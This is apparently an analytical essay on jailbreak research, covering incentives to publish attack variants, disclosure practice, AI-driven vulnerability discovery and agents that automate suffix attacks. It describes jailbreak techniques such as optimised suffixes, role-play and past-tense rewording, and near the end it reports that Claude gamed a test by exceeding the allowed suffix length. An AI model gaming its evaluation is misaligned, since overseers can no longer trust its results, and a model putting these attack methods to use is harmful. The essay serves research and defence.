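CaMeL can tolerate a deceived model because the model's output can cause harm only through a later action, which the interpreter can block. In most jailbreaks, the user wants the text itself. Once someone has read instructions for making a weapon, the system has no later step to block. Narisetty and colleagues distinguish a chatbot that says something harmful (a content failure) from an agent that does something harmful (an authorisation failure). Microsoft similarly advises developers that they don't need FIDES if the worst outcome is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action".

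CaMeL's labels don't help against jailbreaks either, because CaMeL trusts the user's request and treats everything else as suspect, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. If the planner accepts a request for ransomware, it will write a plan for producing it, and the interpreter will carry out the plan. The harmful knowledge may come from the model's own parameters, in which case there is no outside source to label. A policy could forbid harmful text, but the interpreter would then need a definition of harm, which jailbreak researchers have been unable to supply.

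Part of the approach also works against jailbreaks when the user needs the model to act. If someone jailbreaks a company's agent and tells it to attack another network, the company can block the connection without knowing how the jailbreak worked. The block protects much less if the user can copy the agent's code and run it on another computer.

The approach also works for chatbots with a narrow purpose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider one that answers questions about medicines and may legally use only the official leaflets. The model can select relevant passages, which the system then displays word for word. Whatever the user writes, the chatbot can't produce anything that isn't in a leaflet, and ordinary code can check this by comparing the texts. A user could still manipulate the model into leaving out a warning. A furniture shop's chatbot could similarly match each question to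 a list of approved requests, but it would turn away reasonable questions that nobody thought to include.

For these products, the restriction is almost a class fix for forbidden output, because the developer can specify exactly what the chatbot may display. A developer can't do this for a general assistant, because people use it to write new code, letters and explanations.

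## Why researchers keep publishing variants, and whether they should

Javier Rando argued in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay for the machine-learning conference ICLR, that researchers should not work on new jailbreaks by default. Rando, who also worked on the ICML 2026 position paper, compared the field to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that teams competed for years to classify slightly more accurately than the previous winner. In his view, many jailbreak papers aim for a slightly higher attack success rate and don't help readers understand why models fail.

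Rando separates finding a new vulnerability from finding a better attack on a known one. The earliest jailbreaks exposed a new vulnerability by showing that rewording a request could get past a refusal. GCG, the best-known program for finding optimised suffixes, and the first attacks in which one language model jailbroke another also exposed new vulnerabilities. GCG's successors mostly did not, and Rando points out that people who test defences still tend to use GCG itself.

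The essay proposes several tests for a paper:

- It should break a model or defence that its designers claim is robust, using requests that the system's own policy says it should refuse.
- It should not add another fictional scenario or another cipher, since everyone knows that role-play and encodings work.
- It should not make a small change to an old attack to get past a patch, since everyone knows that patches leave the flaw in place.
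- It may explore a new threat model, for instance in systems that read images or act as agents.

These tests are hard to apply without agreeing on what counts as the same vulnerability. If the flaw is that rewording can defeat a refusal, every jailbreak since 2022 is a variant, including GCG. If each technique exploits its own gap in training, many of them are new. The surveys of jailbreaks disagree about causes, so they can't settle the matter.

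Rando's own example suggests a better test. The essay praises return-into-libc, the kind of attack Peslyak used to get around his own Linux patch. It was technically a variant, since it exploited the same overflows as before, but it refuted the assumption behind the patch, that attackers had to supply their own code. Jailbreak researchers could likewise name the assumption a paper refutes and say who was relying on it. A systematic way past Circuit Breakers would pass this test, because the defence's designers assumed that harmful answers leave a recognisable pattern inside the model, but a new role-play scenario for a model that nobody believed could resist role-play would fail.

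### Where the buffer overflows went

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* presents research on memory corruption as the example to follow. Rando writes that academics did not follow Levy's 1996 article with hundreds of papers that each described another buffer overflow. The important work introduced new ways to exploit overflows or new defences against them.

That seems right about academic papers, but people published huge numbers of variants elsewhere, in vendors' advisories, the CVE list, hacker magazines and mailing lists such as Bugtraq. *Phrack*, which published Levy's article, still thanks the hacker community for sending in "papers". In *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, Bratus and colleagues suggest that people at first thought of some exploit techniques as "just handy tricks".

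Academics eventually made room for this work. WOOT, a USENIX meeting on offensive security, accepted 18 papers for its 18th edition in 2024. It also opened a track for practitioners whose existing work deserved a more formal write-up, according to USENIX's *Message from the WOOT ’24 Program Co-Chairs* (2024).

The older outlets suited variants well. An advisory tells the users of one program that it has a flaw and where to get the fix, and it doesn't have to explain overflows in general. The classification behind the CVE list makes another instance even easier to record. *Buffer Overflows*, a university wiki page, shows how it groups stack overflows, heap overflows and out-of-bounds reads under a single parent class.

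Jailbreaks fit the CVE system badly. A CVE entry normally names a product and the versions that need repair. One role-play trick, however, may work to some extent on a dozen models, and no developer can release a fix that eliminates role-play. So someone who finds a new jailbreak and wants credit has a good reason to write a paper.

### What another variant is good for

Colleagues who read drafts of Rando's essay objected, among other things, that incremental work draws people into the field and builds shared knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would rather see newcomers learn on more promising problems. Rando's preference is difficult to test, because nobody can observe what the same people would have found on other problems. The record on adversarial examples is not encouraging, since a large community has worked on them without finding a fix.

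Others told Rando that deployed systems are becoming more robust. Rando agrees but attributes the improvement to the use of closed systems with many components, and notes that people have found some way to break all of them. The AI Security Institute's tests support both parts of this answer, but they do not show that published variants caused the improvement.

The best practical argument for variants is that defenders use them, as Anthropic does in training its classifiers and OpenAI in testing new models. A slightly altered jailbreak also shows whether a patch has blocked more than the exact wording someone reported. Rando would say researchers already know the answer, but a company about to release a model needs to know it for that particular patch. None of this requires a paper, though, because the company can get the prompts and a record of what happened from a test suite.

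### Why attacks are easier to publish

Researchers keep publishing new jailbreaks even when each one adds little. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, blames the way the field rewards work. An attack paper needs to show only one failure, perhaps on one version of one model, while a defence paper has to show that something works against many attacks on many models without making the models less useful. Even then, a later paper may prove it wrong.

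Zhang went through the papers cited in 16 academic surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on which surveys are included. One survey, on attacks without access to a model's internals, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. Without it, the others cite 615 attacks and 558 defences, counting a paper each time a survey cites it. Leaving out a survey of provable defences instead pushes the ratio to almost two to one. Two other findings are better evidence than the overall ratio. Eleven of the 16 surveys cite more attacks than defences, and the imbalance is larger in security conferences and journals, which published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defences, than in AI venues, which published 332 and 297.

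Reliable yearly counts of jailbreak papers are hard to find, but Zhang's figures for four surveys of language-model security give a rough idea of the balance between attacks and defences. Each survey cites between 25 and 53 attack papers and between 8 and 31 defences, and only one cites more defences than attacks.

*The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, an opinion post by a researcher, describes how reviewers treat defence papers. When someone submits a defence that stops 95% of attacks, the reviewers ask about the other 5%, then about an attack that came out two weeks earlier. According to the post, several researchers left defence work because a new attack might take three months and a defence a year. This is one person's account, and reviewers have also been far too lenient, as the many broken defences for image classifiers show. Perhaps reviewers should ask for one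 serious attempt to break the particular defence instead of wide coverage of known attacks. The post recommends rewarding a defence that stops 60% of attacks and explains why it fails on the rest.

Success rates add to the problem because they make papers so easy to rank. Suppose a published attack succeeds on 60% of requests, and a researcher's new version is really no better. On a test of 100 requests, the new version still has about an 18% chance of scoring 65 or more. If the researcher tries five such versions and reports the best, the chance of an apparent five-point improvement is

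1 − (1 − 0.18)^5 ≈ 63%

This treats the five tests as independent, which they would not quite be, but it shows how little a small gain means. Even repeating the same attack can change its success rate by as much as the "5%" improvements that Rando complains about. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, reproduced 30 published jailbreaks under conditions as close to the originals as they could manage, and their success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cites several other recent works that question comparisons between papers.

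Companies also change or withdraw closed models without notice, so a result can go out of date before anyone checks it. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models on many kinds of tasks. The median model was 474 days old when the study of it appeared. Most of these publications were journal articles. Jailbreak papers usually come out faster, as preprints, so their delay is probably shorter. Frequent model releases also keep new papers coming, because researchers can try an old technique on each new model.

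### Smaller problems with clear answers

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that researchers should stop taking on the whole problem in every paper. A typical jailbreak experiment combines several uncertainties, including what counts as harmful, how good the search for attacks is and how well another model judges the replies. If an attack fails, researchers can't tell whether the model was robust or the attack was weak.

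Schwinn and colleagues suggest tasks that separate these questions. One is to get a model to use a slur, which a simple program can detect. In another, developers train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a certain hidden input. An attack that reveals the key therefore exists, and a search that fails to find one is weak. They also ask academics to work mainly on open models, where even small ones remain hard to protect, and ask companies to keep unchanged versions of closed models available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

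Suffixes generated by GCG worked on large commercial models in 2023, and developers soon updated some of those models to resist them. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the developers made the models more robust or trained a filter to recognise the suffixes.

Schwinn and colleagues raise the main objection to their own proposal, which is that simplified tasks can miss what real attackers do. People found that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or asking politely, was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time. Automated attacks had not revealed either weakness. A field that worked only on simplified tasks might never have noticed them, so it also needs people who experiment with real products. But one paper is enough to report the past-tense trick, and publishing many more on other grammatical variations would need a better reason.

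### Papers, bounties and private reports

By his own count, Carlini has published more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else combined, but he has left many other exploits unpublished. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) recalls reporting about a hundred flaws in web applications to their developers, mostly without publishing anything, because "there wasn't really anything to be learned by this specific exploit". He and a colleague later found that more than half of the Chrome extensions they studied were vulnerable. They reported those flaws privately too, but then published their findings, because fixing those extensions would not stop other programmers from making the same mistakes.

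His rule is that the easier a flaw is to patch, the longer a researcher should wait before publishing it. If nobody can patch it, as with a broken encryption method, waiting only lets more people start depending on the flawed system.

With a jailbreak of a hosted model, there is a reason to tell the company first, because it can block the reported technique within days or weeks, and a reason to publish the general lesson, because it can't block the whole class. The rule is harder to apply to open-weight models. Their developers can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so by Carlini's rule one should publish at once. But he argues for speed because it warns people who might rely on the broken system. The likely victim of a jailbreak is often someone who never used the model and can do nothing with the warning, so the case for publishing a working prompt quickly is much weaker.

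Contests and bounties can collect far more variants than journals can. In one contest on models that read images, Gray Swan received 41,233 submissions and confirmed 14,448 jailbreaks for a prize pool of $60,000, or about $4 per jailbreak. At that price, a graduate student has little reason to spend months finding one more.

| Where a variant goes | Who can learn from it | What the finder gets | Main weakness |
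|---|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | everyone, including attackers | credit that counts towards a career | rewards high success rates |
| Bounty or contest | the sponsor, and others if it publishes the results | money | sponsor decides what counts |
| Private report | the developer first, often the public later | credit, sometimes money | depends on the developer to act |
| Public database | everyone | a named entry | explains little about causes |

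Secrecy causes problems too. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, for example, security professionals signed a letter apparently without reading the report. Other developers also can't check their models for a weakness that a competitor keeps secret.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* proposes a compromise in which researchers keep exact prompts, templates and attack code out of public view, and tell developers which property failed and by what general mechanism. Developers couldn't tune their models to test prompts they had never seen. Trusted reviewers could inspect the full evidence, and timestamped submissions would let researchers prove who found a variant first and get credit for it without publishing a paper. But everyone else would have to trust the reviewers, which is hard to reconcile with Schwinn and colleagues' call for open and repeatable tests.

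### When machines find the flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to the volunteers and companies that maintain them. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a public security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

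| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Among the flaws that Anthropic has reported, the share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the larger total of candidate findings had reached 37,966, and that Anthropic said in October it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

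VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It counted 15 new fixes since early September, compared with almost 12,000 new findings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not describing vulnerabilities.

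The ledger counts fewer fixes than Anthropic's dashboard, and both leave out a lot. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may find and patch flaws in their own products without announcing them. Developers also usually get about 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so many of the autumn's findings were not yet due for a fix. But this does not explain the curl reports, and VulnCheck is right that people cannot check and repair flaws as fast as the models find them.

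When a maintainer already has a long queue of flaws to repair, finding one more is worth little unless it is unusually dangerous. A fix that prevents a whole class of flaws becomes more valuable because it shortens the queue. Suppose a team can repair 100 flaws a month and a model finds 1,000. If the model found 2,000, the team would still repair 100, but a safer language that prevented half of the original 1,000 would leave 500 fewer to repair each month. Attackers can use similar models, however, which makes each unrepaired flaw more dangerous. Models are also still getting better at finding flaws. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's November model finds bugs better than its previous one.

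### When machines write the jailbreak papers

AI agents can now do much of the work in a typical paper on optimised suffixes. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received 33 published attack methods, the results of each and a fixed computing budget. About 100 times per run, an agent proposed a new method, programmed it, tested it and studied the result.

One target was an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On requests about weapons of mass destruction that the agents had not seen, the best published method succeeded against it 48% of the time and the best new one 80%. In another run, the agents only had to make small models produce random strings of text. The methods they found there also worked every time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best older method worked 82% of the time after automatic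 tuning. This is good evidence for Schwinn and colleagues' argument that researchers can learn something useful from a simple task unrelated to harm.

The agents mostly combined published ideas and adjusted their settings, and new ideas were rare. This is the kind of research that Rando asks people to stop doing, and the agents did it better than the people had. They also needed full access to the model's parameters, so the result is weaker evidence about closed systems or about jailbreaks written in ordinary language, where people still have an advantage.

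Automation also makes existing variants easier to use. Fang and colleagues built agents that turn a jailbreak paper into a working test in 28 minutes on average. They ran all 30 of the attacks on the same ten models with the same judge. A developer could keep such a collection up to date and run it before every release.

This weakens the case for one more human-written variant, but *Claudini* also contains some evidence that the old ones were useful. The agents did much worse when they started with only GCG and an internet connection. On one measure of error, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 without it. The successors to GCG added little individually but helped the agents considerably as a collection. However, the agents have now used that collection, and a person who adds a thirty-fourth method of the same kind is competing with a program that can try 100 in a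 run.

Defence testing may change more. Schwinn and colleagues feared that few outsiders would attack other people's language-model defences, because doing so takes so much time and computing power. *Claudini* argues that designers should at least have to show that a defence survives this sort of automated search. Such a rule would catch weak defences before publication, though surviving would prove little, for the reason Anderson gave about tiger teams. Somebody also has to watch the agents, because late in one run Claude ran out of real improvements and began to game the test, for instance by making its suffixes longer than the rules allowed.

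Classifications that are specific enough to test stand to gain the most from experiments that are easy to run. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which turns jailbreak papers into reusable tests, calls for each attack's preconditions to be stated in a checkable form. "The target reads outside material with citations before it answers" can be checked, whereas "LLMs trust authority" is too vague. Carlstedt and colleagues described software flaws in much the same way in 1975, but had no program that could search for them in every system. Agents could now try every pair of jailbreak techniques in a catalogue on a new model and record both failures and successes. If a researcher predicted before the tests which pairs would fail and why, Rando might want to read the resulting paper.
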